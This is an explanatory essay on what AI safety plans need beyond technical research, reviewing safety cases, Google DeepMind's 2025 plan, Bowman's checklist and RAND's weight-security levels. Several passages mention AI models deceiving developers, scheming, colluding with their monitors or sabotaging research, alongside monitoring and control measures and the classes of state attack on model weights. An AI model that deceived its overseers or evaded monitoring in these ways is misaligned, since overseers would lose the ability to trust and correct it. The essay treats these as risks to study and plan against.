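# What AI safety plans need that technical research cannot supply: security, time and institutions

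## What a safety plan's links are and how research coverage is audited

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it deals with frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The worry is that future models could help people build weapons, or could pursue their own aims and escape human control. Technical research addresses a large part of this problem. Alignment research, for instance, looks for ways to make a model reliably do what people intend. But a company with excellent alignment methods could still have its model stolen by a foreign intelligence service, or could skip those methods because a rival was about to release a model first.

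An end-to-end safety plan describes how to get from today's AI systems to very capable ones without catastrophe, and names each condition that must hold for the plan, or one of its routes, to succeed. These conditions are the plan's links. Some links are research problems. Others are non-research dependencies, which would remain unmet even if all the relevant research succeeded, because someone must also decide, pay, enforce or agree.

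A coverage audit checks whether existing research addresses every link in a safety plan. The auditor lists the links, notes the research that bears on each, and looks for links with little or none. This works well for research problems, since the gaps show funders where to send people. Audits can go wrong when a link depends on something other than research, such as a treaty. An auditor who treats a missing treaty as an ordinary gap will recommend more papers. If there are already plenty of papers on treaties, the auditor may mark the link as covered even though no government has signed anything. Leaving treaties out because they aren't research makes the plan look more complete than it is.

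### Safety cases and their assumptions

The closest thing in current practice to a written-out chain of links is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system can go ahead. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing.

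*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a safety case for a current model might look like. Its main claim is that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the system couldn't cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks each of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence is test results and reports from red-teamers (people who attack the system to find its weaknesses). The case holds only under certain assumptions. One is that better tools and prompting won't extend the model's abilities past a certain limit; if they do, the developer must write a new case.

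These assumptions usually include conditions that technical research cannot supply. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for building a case, and the third step is to justify claims about the deployment setting. It gives two examples of such claims: that the "AI system weights are secure from human actors", weights being the numbers that make up a trained model, and that companies with permission to train the model further will keep to the terms of service. Security depends on budgets, guards and how hard a foreign state tries to steal the weights, and compliance depends on contracts and someone's readiness to enforce them, rather than on how the model behaves.

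Clymer and colleagues want developers to argue for these claims, not just assert them. But the sixteen example arguments they rate concern what the AI systems can do, what they would do, and whether people could trust them as advisers on safety. The developer deals with the deployment assumptions first, as groundwork.

Later work has the same tilt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' policies for managing severe risks, and one criterion is whether a policy states the assumptions its safeguards need. One framework got 50% on this criterion because it acknowledged that safety cases rest on many assumptions but didn't spell them out. The scorers suggest it could have listed, for example, that the model's written-out reasoning is faithful, that the red team is skilled enough, and that the model and its monitor don't collude. These suggestions are sensible,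 but they are all about whether the safeguards work, not whether managers would act on what the safeguards found.

Feakins and colleagues argue from an engineering perspective that AI safety cases focus too much on the moment of deployment, when a developer has tested a finished system and found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test planes not crashing is only a small part of the argument for their safety. They also criticise an earlier paper on safety cases for implying that arguments from organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. They suspect the reverse, which would mean that conditions outside research become more important as models improve.

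Developers have begun to extend safety cases to training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also includes training in its definition of a safety case.

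The same institute has the closest published practice to a coverage audit. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's Alignment Team proposed breaking alignment proposals down into sketches of safety cases, leaving holes where the argument lacks support, and finding researchers to fill them. The aim was to address a coordination problem. The most useful work depends on what everybody else is doing, but these dependencies are hard to see, so researchers drift towards elegant or tractable problems and neglect others that matter just as much to the whole.

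The team's first worked example was debate, a training method built around a game that honest, accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer relying on it would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has in fact taught the system to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the system plays it well enough.
3. The system's behaviour stays similar once it is in use.
4. Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

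Splitting the proposal this way gives theorists and experimenters separate problems to work on in parallel, and the team thought there were enough problems to occupy ten times as many theorists. But all four claims are about the method and the model. Even if researchers established all four, a developer might still decline to use debate because it slowed down a release.

### The research test

One question separates the two kinds of link: if researchers published the best possible work on this link tomorrow, would the link hold?

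One link in a safety plan might be "developers can tell whether a model is deceiving them". If a research group released a detector that caught deception in any model, cheaply and with hardly any errors, this link would hold once some engineering was done. Work in this direction is under way at OpenAI, a frontier developer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an agreement under which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, places a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether hard testing brings out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Research can answer these questions, but the work also depends on an institutional condition, because the team sees what OpenAI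 lets it see. thezvi considers this access weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

Another link is "the company stops a training run when the evidence calls for it". Even if the company had the same perfect detector, and it showed that a half-trained model was hiding plans for sabotage, the run would continue until somebody with authority ended it. Internal rules can make that more likely. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's guidelines would give each of several senior managers a veto over a run, and would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. But a company that writes its own rules can usually rewrite them, and stopping is expensive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, relays OpenAI's account that pausing its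 own training hurt its competitive position, and that it didn't know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Good evidence from research makes a stop more likely because it makes the decision easier to defend to investors, but it doesn't guarantee a stop, so the link fails the test.

Data centre inspection is a link that research can supply only in part. Suppose that two countries agree to limit the training of very large models, and each wants to check on the other. Inspectors need instruments, such as a tamper-evident chip that records what a data centre's processors have been doing. Perfect research would deliver the chip, but somebody must still admit the inspectors, pay for the hardware and decide what to do about a violation. It makes sense to split a link like this into "reliable instruments exist" and "both governments admit them and act on the readings", and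 to test the two parts separately. An auditor who keeps the link whole has to misclassify it, either as covered by research or as a place where research can't help.

As the splitting suggests, the test is sensitive to wording. "A deception detector exists" passes, but "Every frontier developer runs a deception detector before release, and heeds it" does not. Phrasing each condition as the existence of a tool could make almost any plan look like pure research. Links should therefore describe the state of the world that the plan needs, including who has to do what.

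Five links that fail the test, wholly or in part, come up again and again in plans for very capable AI:

- **Weight security.** The developer must keep its model weights away from thieves, including states, because whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- **Willingness to pause.** Somebody with the power to stop training or release must use it when the evidence is bad, even if competitors carry on.
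- **Slack.** Part of a developer's or country's lead over its nearest rival, or of a delay that rivals have agreed on, must actually go to safety work; Sam Bowman, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, warns that developers can't count on waiting the many years that a deep understanding of AI systems might take.
- **Enforcement.** A regulator must find breaches and act on them, which presupposes binding rules of the kind that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asks the US Congress for in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.
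- **International agreement.** Governments must reach a deal and keep it, so that caution in one country doesn't simply hand the lead to another.

### Chains and alternative routes

If every link in a plan is necessary, the plan's chance of success is a product. For links L1 to Ln:

P(success) = P(L1) × P(L2 | L1) × … × P(Ln | L1, …, Ln−1)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability that link 2 holds given that link 1 does, and each later factor is conditional on all the links before it. The conditions matter because links tend to hold or fail together. For example, a government competent enough to enforce its own AI rules is probably also better at negotiating a treaty. Treating the links as independent and multiplying their separate probabilities therefore gives a figure that is too low.

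No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot be larger than its smallest factor. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer would stop when it needed to, given that all the earlier links held. Then the plan has at most a 30% chance of success, however much the other links improve. This is the main reason for an audit to keep links that no research programme can fill, because leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of 1.

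Real plans often have more than one route to safety. If either of two routes, A and B, would be enough, then:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach, with layers of protection such as sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) and monitoring, so that if one fails, others still help. The gain shrinks when the routes share a link. Sandboxing and monitoring both depend on the company acting when something goes wrong, and neither protects against a stolen copy of the model running on someone else's computers. If both of the 50% routes also needed a shared link with a 30% chance of holding, and were independent once it held, the combined chance would fall from 75% to 22.5%.

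### Pillars and playbooks

People in AI safety have for some years separated research from the other conditions a safety plan needs, but they have disagreed about whether these conditions form a chain. The three pillars model divides success into technical alignment research, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy a dangerous system. It concerns the arrival of AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all domains, and assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would be fatal.

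The model treats the pillars as partial substitutes. Humanity needs 100 points in total, which could come as 33, 33 and 34 or as 90, 5 and 5. A cheap alignment method that anyone could apply would require very little from executives and diplomats, but developers would still have to adopt it, so each pillar needs at least a minimum. In one of the model's scenarios, coordination fails when the technical work is almost good enough. A careful company has nearly finished an aligned AGI when it receives false intelligence that a competitor is about to deploy. It releases its own system before it is sure the system is aligned, and the system turns out to be unaligned.

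Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, proposes a set of measures that each improve the odds of avoiding disaster, whether or not the others work out. He calls this a playbook rather than a plan because, to him, a plan suggests that failure is nearly certain unless people achieve several difficult things, and he thinks there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding disaster even without much further effort. His four measures are alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. He says that standards and security were getting little emphasis at the time from people worried about existential risk. He is ambivalent about careful companies because outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a company's leaders will behave well, and he discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic.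 Todd's later list, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, similarly includes technical research alongside proposals such as a third-party body that would test the latest models and publish the results.

If Karnofsky is right, the product formula is too pessimistic for the problem as a whole, because most of the links aren't strictly necessary, but it still applies within a single route. His case for careful companies, for example, requires a company to get several months ahead and then use the time for automated safety research instead of a bigger lead. An audit therefore has to record which links each route needs before it scores anything. The playbook also depends on more than research. Three of its four measures need somebody to adopt a standard, run a company carefully or pay for better security, and the fourth needs developers to use what the researchers find.

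## Google DeepMind's 2025 plan and Bowman's checklist

Employees of frontier developers have written some of the attempts at a whole safety plan. These plans are useful to an auditor because the developers would have to carry them out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, aims to build AGI without severe harm. Seven months earlier, in September 2024, Sam Bowman published a checklist of what Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, would need to do. Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, but he was giving his own view and expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

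### The scope of the DeepMind plan

By severe harm, Shah and colleagues mean incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity, and they leave it to society to decide exactly where the line falls. The AI they have in mind matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort its risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user sets out to cause harm.
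- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to create.

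To prevent misuse, the company tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If the model does, the company restricts who can use it, monitors what they do with it and secures the weights, then has a red team try to get past these defences.

The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, which gets difficult once people can no longer tell whether its work is good. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI systems to help with the judging, an approach they call amplified oversight. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, the lawyer can quickly decide whether it is real. The second line of defence is to assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee the company doesn't trust, giving it few permissions and having other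 AI systems watch its output.

### Fast progress and calendar time

The plan rests on five assumptions about how AGI will arrive. Three are that developers will keep using roughly today's methods, that AI won't stop at human level, and that the timing is very uncertain, though Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030. The other two matter more for institutions. One is that progress may accelerate, because AI systems that do AI research could produce systems that are better at it, which would speed up the research further.

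The case for taking this seriously draws on a model from the economics of growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort going into it:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c, then effort is c × A, and the equation becomes:

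dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1)

The growth rate keeps rising when the exponent on A is above 1, which happens when λ/β is above 1. Shah and colleagues take their estimates of this ratio from Erdil and colleagues, who put it at 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, with a standard error of 0.15. In the other fields the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the need for experiments, which makes it overstate growth, and holds computing power fixed, which makes it understate growth. It is therefore uncertain whether a runaway loop would happen, but the evidence gives planners enough reason to prepare for one.

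In a runaway loop, developers might have very little calendar time to notice a problem and respond. Shah and colleagues therefore favour safeguards that a developer can add to its current training methods at short notice, and expect AI to take over more of the safety work as progress speeds up. Both would help researchers keep up, but would do little for a board or a regulator, which would also have to make decisions faster.

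The remaining assumption is approximate continuity, which means that capability won't jump by a large amount when computing power, data and research effort rise gradually. The assumption doesn't limit how fast capability improves over calendar time. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a year's worth of improvement would arrive in about five weeks, and the assumption could still hold. It covers only developers that increase their inputs in moderate steps, so the company has to do the same to rely on it.

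### Governance and weight security

Shah and colleagues write that technical work is "only half of the picture" and that governance is "equally if not more important". If one developer protects its model against misuse and another doesn't, an attacker can use the unprotected model, so every frontier developer needs to adopt the safeguards. Similarly, a careful company achieves little by slowing down if a reckless one races ahead. Shah and colleagues want broad agreement on standards and hope that their paper helps, but they treat the wider work of getting that agreement as out of scope.

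Google DeepMind's plan does cover the security of model weights. Its measures start with giving access only to staff who need it, for only as long as they need it. Software that uses the weights should go through a narrow interface, and ideally the weights would stay encrypted even while the model is running, inside protected areas of the processor called hardware enclaves. This technology already exists, but using it for training would require large changes to a company's infrastructure and make it harder for engineers to find faults, so somebody has to accept slower research in return for safer weights. The plan's section on weights sets no target for which thieves the measures should stop, though RAND, an American research organisation, has a scale of security levels for this purpose.

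### Eight conditions and the research test

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* is a blog post whose writer considers the DeepMind plan the best from any frontier developer. The writer drafted it shortly after April 2025, finished it about a year later, and was unsure by then how the companies' plans had changed. The post lists eight conditions that the DeepMind plan depends on:

1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
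2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to handle them.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
5. The AI that helps to align later AI is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
6. Google puts enough of its computing power into speeding up alignment research, even if something else would be more profitable.
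7. AI that is useful enough to solve alignment isn't already an existential threat.
8. AI that falls short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

Technical research could supply some of these. A perfect method for bringing out hidden capabilities would give developers the tests they need. Working out what level of capability is dangerous is mostly research too, although society has to decide how much harm is too much. Aligning the AI assistants, or catching the misaligned ones, is a problem for alignment researchers.

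Other conditions are facts that nobody can change. Whether AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment depends on how hard alignment is, and even the best research might show that it can't. Whether capabilities will make large jumps is also mostly outside anyone's control, though a developer can lower the risk by taking smaller steps. Whether a useful AI assistant would already be a threat depends partly on the assistant and partly on how good researchers can make the safeguards around it. Such conditions don't fit the research test well, because research can only find out whether they hold. They aren't non-research dependencies either, because no decision, budget or treaty could make them true.

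Technical research cannot determine how Google uses its computing power. Shah and colleagues say that developers may need to invest more in automated safety research if automation turns out to favour capabilities, but they leave the details to future work, and no published result can make executives spend the money. Research can only partly secure enough time, which depends both on how fast researchers can produce safeguards and on whether the company and its rivals will wait for them.

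The post overstates how much the plan relies on AI to do alignment research, and half of the eight conditions come from that supposed reliance. Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with OpenAI's focus on automating alignment research, and treat automation as a way to go faster rather than the main goal. They think superintelligence would require bootstrapping, in which aligned AI systems align their successors better than people could, but they leave the risks specific to superintelligence for later. The plan for the next few generations of models could therefore succeed without bootstrapping, unless progress became too fast for human safety researchers to keep up.

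The post is too optimistic on one point. It says it would be enough for the AI assistants to be aligned, or easy to catch misbehaving, or safe to use even if unaligned. Shah and colleagues argue that only the first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes bootstrapping possible. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, but it can't make the model try its best, and sabotage is hard to spot in novel research.

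The post also goes too far in concluding that the whole plan fails if any one condition is not met. If tests missed a dangerous biological capability, for example, the safeguards against misuse might come too late, but the defences against a misaligned model could still work.

The list's omissions matter more for an audit than these details. The eight conditions leave out the security of the weights and the need for every frontier developer to adopt the safeguards, although Shah and colleagues discuss both. The post warns that the plan depends on many more conditions than these eight, but an auditor who worked from its list would find one clear case of a company decision and miss the places where the plan most needs outsiders.

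### Depth-first and breadth-first plans

The post mainly criticizes such plans for being depth-first, meaning that they follow a single sequence of steps. If each step depends on a different condition, the plan fails when any one of those conditions is false. With eight independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 43%.

A breadth-first plan consists of several actions that work under different conditions. Action X needs condition A. Action Y works even if A is false, but needs B. Action Z works even if A and B are both false, but needs C. If the three conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, such a plan succeeds 87.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a plan that needs all three.

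*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* says DeepMind's two lines of defence have some breadth, but asks for more at every level of a plan. Its example of a broad plan is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers four possible futures and how each could end well. Barnett and Scher prefer the future they call "Off Switch and Halt". The post says this is because it depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed. A footnote corrects the first reason by explaining that paths should be compared by the probability that all their conditions hold together, so a path with three likely conditions is better than one with a single unlikely condition.

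DeepMind's two lines of defence both depend on secure weights, though. Anyone who stole the weights would escape the monitoring and could use further training to remove many of the safeguards inside the model.

One commenter on the post doubted that there was much room for breadth. If progress is smooth, the commenter argued, humanity has to build a chain of AI systems in which each reliably aligns the next. Let P(x, y, t) be the probability that people and trusted AI systems at capability level x can align a system at level y if they spend time t on it. If P approached 1 as t grew, people could choose capability steps and waiting times that kept every handover safe. The commenter found it hard to raise P and very easy to lower it, for example with methods that hide the AI's reasoning. Even in this model, companies decide how large t is, and a developer that expects to lose its lead next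 month will choose a small t even if a safe handover needs more time.

### Bowman's three stages

Bowman divides his checklist into three stages around transformative AI (TAI), by which he means AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. The first stage, preparation before TAI exists, has nineteen goals. The second has six goals and begins when the best models start to qualify as TAI. AI systems then do much of the remaining safety research. The third stage, in which the best models are broadly superhuman, has no goals.

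Much of the first stage is technical: aligning early TAI, building safeguards that hold even if a model tries to cause harm, and working out how to test for the next level of danger. But the first item on the list is a business goal, staying close to the frontier. Bowman thinks this is perhaps Anthropic's top priority during preparation, because safety researchers need access to frontier models. The goal is subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints, so the plan needs Anthropic to be competitive but willing to give up its position when the evidence on safety is bad.

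The security goals get harder as the models improve. Before TAI, Anthropic would have to work up to protecting its weights from all but the most sophisticated state attackers. Once TAI exists, the company would need to withstand top-priority attacks by the most advanced states, probably with measures such as air gaps, which cut computers off from outside networks. Bowman accepts that this would severely restrict how most researchers work. Research secrets are a separate problem, because an employee who leaves can't memorise a model's weights but can easily remember an idea that takes two sentences to explain.

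Several goals on Bowman's checklist depend on decisions by Anthropic's leaders. One is to prepare for a pause in developing and deploying new frontier models, with no guarantee of when work could resume. In the worst case a pause could threaten the company's survival, and Bowman wants enough financial and practical planning to make the damage recoverable. He also proposes a test for written safety policies, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If another developer adopted Anthropic's policy and put it in the hands of somebody who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense, a well-written policy would still keep that developer safe, or at least make its failures very visible. Visible failures only help if somebody outside the developer can respond to them.

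The clearest call for outside institutions concerns safety cases. Anthropic's board has the final say on high-stakes decisions, supported by a trust with a controlling role. Bowman expects the board to decide reasonably, but thinks others will struggle to trust the process unless Anthropic commits to defer to independent organisations as they become capable of judging safety cases. He considers the need for such organisations the most urgent safety issue that Anthropic can't directly address. Because they have to be free of conflicts of interest, he thinks the company can do very little to create them. One commenter thought Anthropic could help considerably, and doubted that the board was an independent check in the meantime, since by default the company's leaders would effectively control it.

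### Handing decisions to institutions

By the third stage, Bowman expects governments and other organisations to be so heavily involved that Anthropic has few major decisions left to make. If any remain, he wants the company to help hand them to institutions or processes with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well. Some of those institutions and processes may not exist yet.

One critic objected that the checklist leaves the hard questions to others without addressing whether anyone is able to answer them. Bowman uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that developers can confidently steer their systems. The critic asked why developers, or the governments that can coerce them, would steer the systems well. Power might corrupt them, or they might have had bad intentions from the start. Even well-meaning institutions would need unusual wisdom, or much faster progress in philosophy,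 to deal with a situation this new. The critic wanted developers to think about how to help, for example by making AI better at philosophy. A second commenter agreed but asked for less, suggesting that since the checklist has room for a future argument that AI will follow instructions, it should also have room for one that AI will do good things.

The checklist partly answers this objection. One goal for the second stage is to deploy AI that helps people make high-stakes decisions, through forecasting, education and building consensus. This could make institutions wiser, and research can supply the tools. But governments would have to want the advice, and a leader corrupted by power might use the same tools to stay in power. Bowman also has a good reason for handing the decisions over, because an AI company lacks the authority and legitimacy to settle society-wide questions alone. But that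 doesn't show that the institutions receiving them will be ready, so the objection still stands.

Another critic would change what happens before the handover. Bowman's plan requires the company to solve the core problems of alignment perfectly during the second stage, or to solve something almost as hard. The critic would rather delay wildly superhuman AI, perhaps for at least five years after TAI, and rely until then on trustworthy AI about as capable as top human experts. This would make the research problem easier, but the US government and its allies would have to stop anyone from building anything smarter. A third commenter doubted that the US government could coordinate a worldwide moratorium, and saw no reason to expect that to change within five years.

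The same critic thought the strongest security should come earlier. The critic expected early TAI to make AI research more than five times as productive, which would already make it extremely attractive to a hostile state. The critic read the checklist as delaying the strongest protection until models are broadly superhuman. If that is right, a company could meet every security goal on schedule and still have its weights stolen when they first became worth a major state operation.

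Both plans need more than research, but they differ in what else they cover. Shah and colleagues say clearly that other developers and effective governance matter, but leave most of that work to others. Bowman gives much more detail about what one company must decide and pay for, but says much less about what its rivals or other countries must do.

| Link | Who could make it hold | Shah and colleagues | Bowman's checklist |
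|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal dangerous capabilities in time | Researchers, and developers who run the tests | Stated | Stated |
| Thieves can't get the weights | Developers | Stated, with no target in the section on weights | Stated, up to the most advanced states |
| Enough computing power goes to safety research | Company executives | Implied | Implied |
| The company holds a model back when safeguards fall short | Executives and boards | Implied | Stated |
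| Rival developers adopt similar safeguards | Rivals and regulators | Stated | Implied, through Anthropic's wish to set industry norms |
| Outsiders scrutinise safety claims | Independent evaluators and governments | Implied, through outside stress tests | Stated, as a need Anthropic can't meet itself |
| Society strengthens its defences against attacks | Governments and infrastructure operators | Stated | Stated |
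| Legitimate institutions make the largest decisions well | Governments and voters | Out of scope, with structural risks | Stated, without steps for getting there |
| Countries agree to limit dangerous development | Governments | Out of scope, with wider governance | Omitted |

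## RAND's security levels: protecting model weights from states

Google DeepMind's plan and Bowman's checklist both depend on the developer preventing theft of its model weights. Thieves could run the model unmonitored and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Even if every technical step of a plan worked, a dangerous model could still end up with people who apply none of the safeguards. Theft also shortens the developer's lead, which leaves less time for safety work.

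Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The loss is also permanent, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

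### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier developers, and with their help sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. Each security level is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

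| Class | Rough size of the operation | Typical attackers | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
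| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading states, in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | SL5 |

The budgets understate what states can do. A state that has spent decades building tools and gaining access to networks can reuse them, so another operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. Known attacks are also a poor guide, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. A developer would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government used its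 power against companies at home.

To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, including exploiting software flaws, stealing login details, tampering with suppliers' products, entering buildings, and bribing or coercing staff. The experts helped rate each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely a single operation by that class was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND then assigned the defence against each attack to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for states, so a company could be secure against criminal gangs and still have no defence against these eight.

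### What each level demands

SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of measures that a well-run technology company should have anyway: strong passwords with a second login factor, frequent software updates, encrypted weights that stay on servers, and guards at the data centre. At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker is already inside, perhaps as an employee. The developer therefore gives fewer people access to the weights, requires them to work through software that hinders copying, and protects the weights with two independent layers of security.

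SL4 requires changes across the whole company. The security team can no longer rely on software alone at critical points, so hardware has to enforce rules such as limits on how fast data can leave. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The company also has to vet its investors, put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals, and maintain four independent layers of security. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the lower levels do.

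At SL5, any copy of the weights that isn't serving customers is kept on a network with no outside connection, and no one may go near it unsupervised. The company makes the hardware and software itself or gets them from an extremely reliable supplier. Protection matches what the US government requires for some of its most secret material, and the number of independent layers of security rises to eight.

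RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of the equipment didn't exist, such as specialised hardware that would hold the weights and answer queries without ever releasing them. RAND left out measures that needed novel research, but thought that developing and installing the rest might take five years. It expected developers to need help from the national security community, and was unsure whether the work would happen unless somebody pushed for it.

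A developer that took every SL5 measure would still get a weaker assurance than at the lower levels. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 by what a system "can likely thwart", but SL5 by what it "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". The experts also disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. An auditor who finds that a developer has taken the SL5 measures should therefore not conclude that states can't steal the weights.

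### Hobbhahn's SL4 requirement

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave his personal view of what a developer should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and wouldn't accept a delay of more than three months. His two minimum requirements were that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming against its developers, and that the model weights have at least SL4 protection by the time AI can replace a top researcher at a frontier developer. Without that protection, he argued, most other alignment work would achieve much less, because nobody could guarantee that whoever ran the model was using the resulting alignment methods. He thought developers probably couldn't implement all of SL5 within two or three years, so they would have to choose which measures mattered most.

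Asher Brass pointed out in a comment on the post that, with security only at SL4, people should expect a state capable of OC5 operations to succeed if it made stealing the weights a top priority. This follows directly from RAND's definitions, and it is a problem for Hobbhahn's plan, which Brass reads as relying partly on the United States keeping a lead and using it responsibly. A top-priority operation is most likely just when Hobbhahn's requirement takes effect, because an AI that can replace a top researcher is about the most valuable thing a rival state could steal.

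Brass saw few ways to stop states from stealing the weights. A government could invest heavily in SL5 and help developers reach it. The rival states could join an international project, though Hobbhahn had assumed there would be no major treaties. Developers could use their own best models to strengthen their defences, but Brass doubted they would try hard enough. If none of these happens, the plan has to work even after the weights are stolen.

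SL4 might not be enough even against standard state operations. It should stop most of them, but the leading states can each run more than 100 a year. Suppose that a state aims 20 such operations at one developer, and that each has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The 5% is only an illustration, and real attempts aren't independent, since a developer that catches one thief will start looking for others. But the developer still has to withstand every attempt for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

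Another commenter objected to Hobbhahn's claim that a plan without his most essential measures would very likely end in catastrophe. The commenter wrote that it wasn't crazy to imagine good outcomes without SL4, even if only by luck. Hobbhahn accepted this and restated his position, writing that going without these measures would clearly be a greater risk than humanity should take.

The objection is correct. Weak security leads to catastrophe only if somebody tries to steal the weights, succeeds, and then causes harm that no other defence can contain. If these steps had chances of 50%, 60% and 30%, each given the one before, the risk of catastrophe from theft would be 9%, which is high for one link but far from certain. An audit should record that 9% rather than omit SL4 or overstate the risk by treating SL4 as strictly necessary.

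### A limit of 100 megabytes a day

One of the strongest defences relies on the size of the weights, which take up terabytes in a frontier model. If hardware limits how much data can leave the building over the network, a thief may need years to get all the weights out.

This limit is central to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and government specialists. They would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site, and have hardware cap the data flowing out. The draft contains no figure for the cap, which should depend on the size of the model and the expected attackers. Suppose it is 100 megabytes a day. One terabyte is a million megabytes, so the time needed is:

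1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per day = 10,000 days ≈ 27 years

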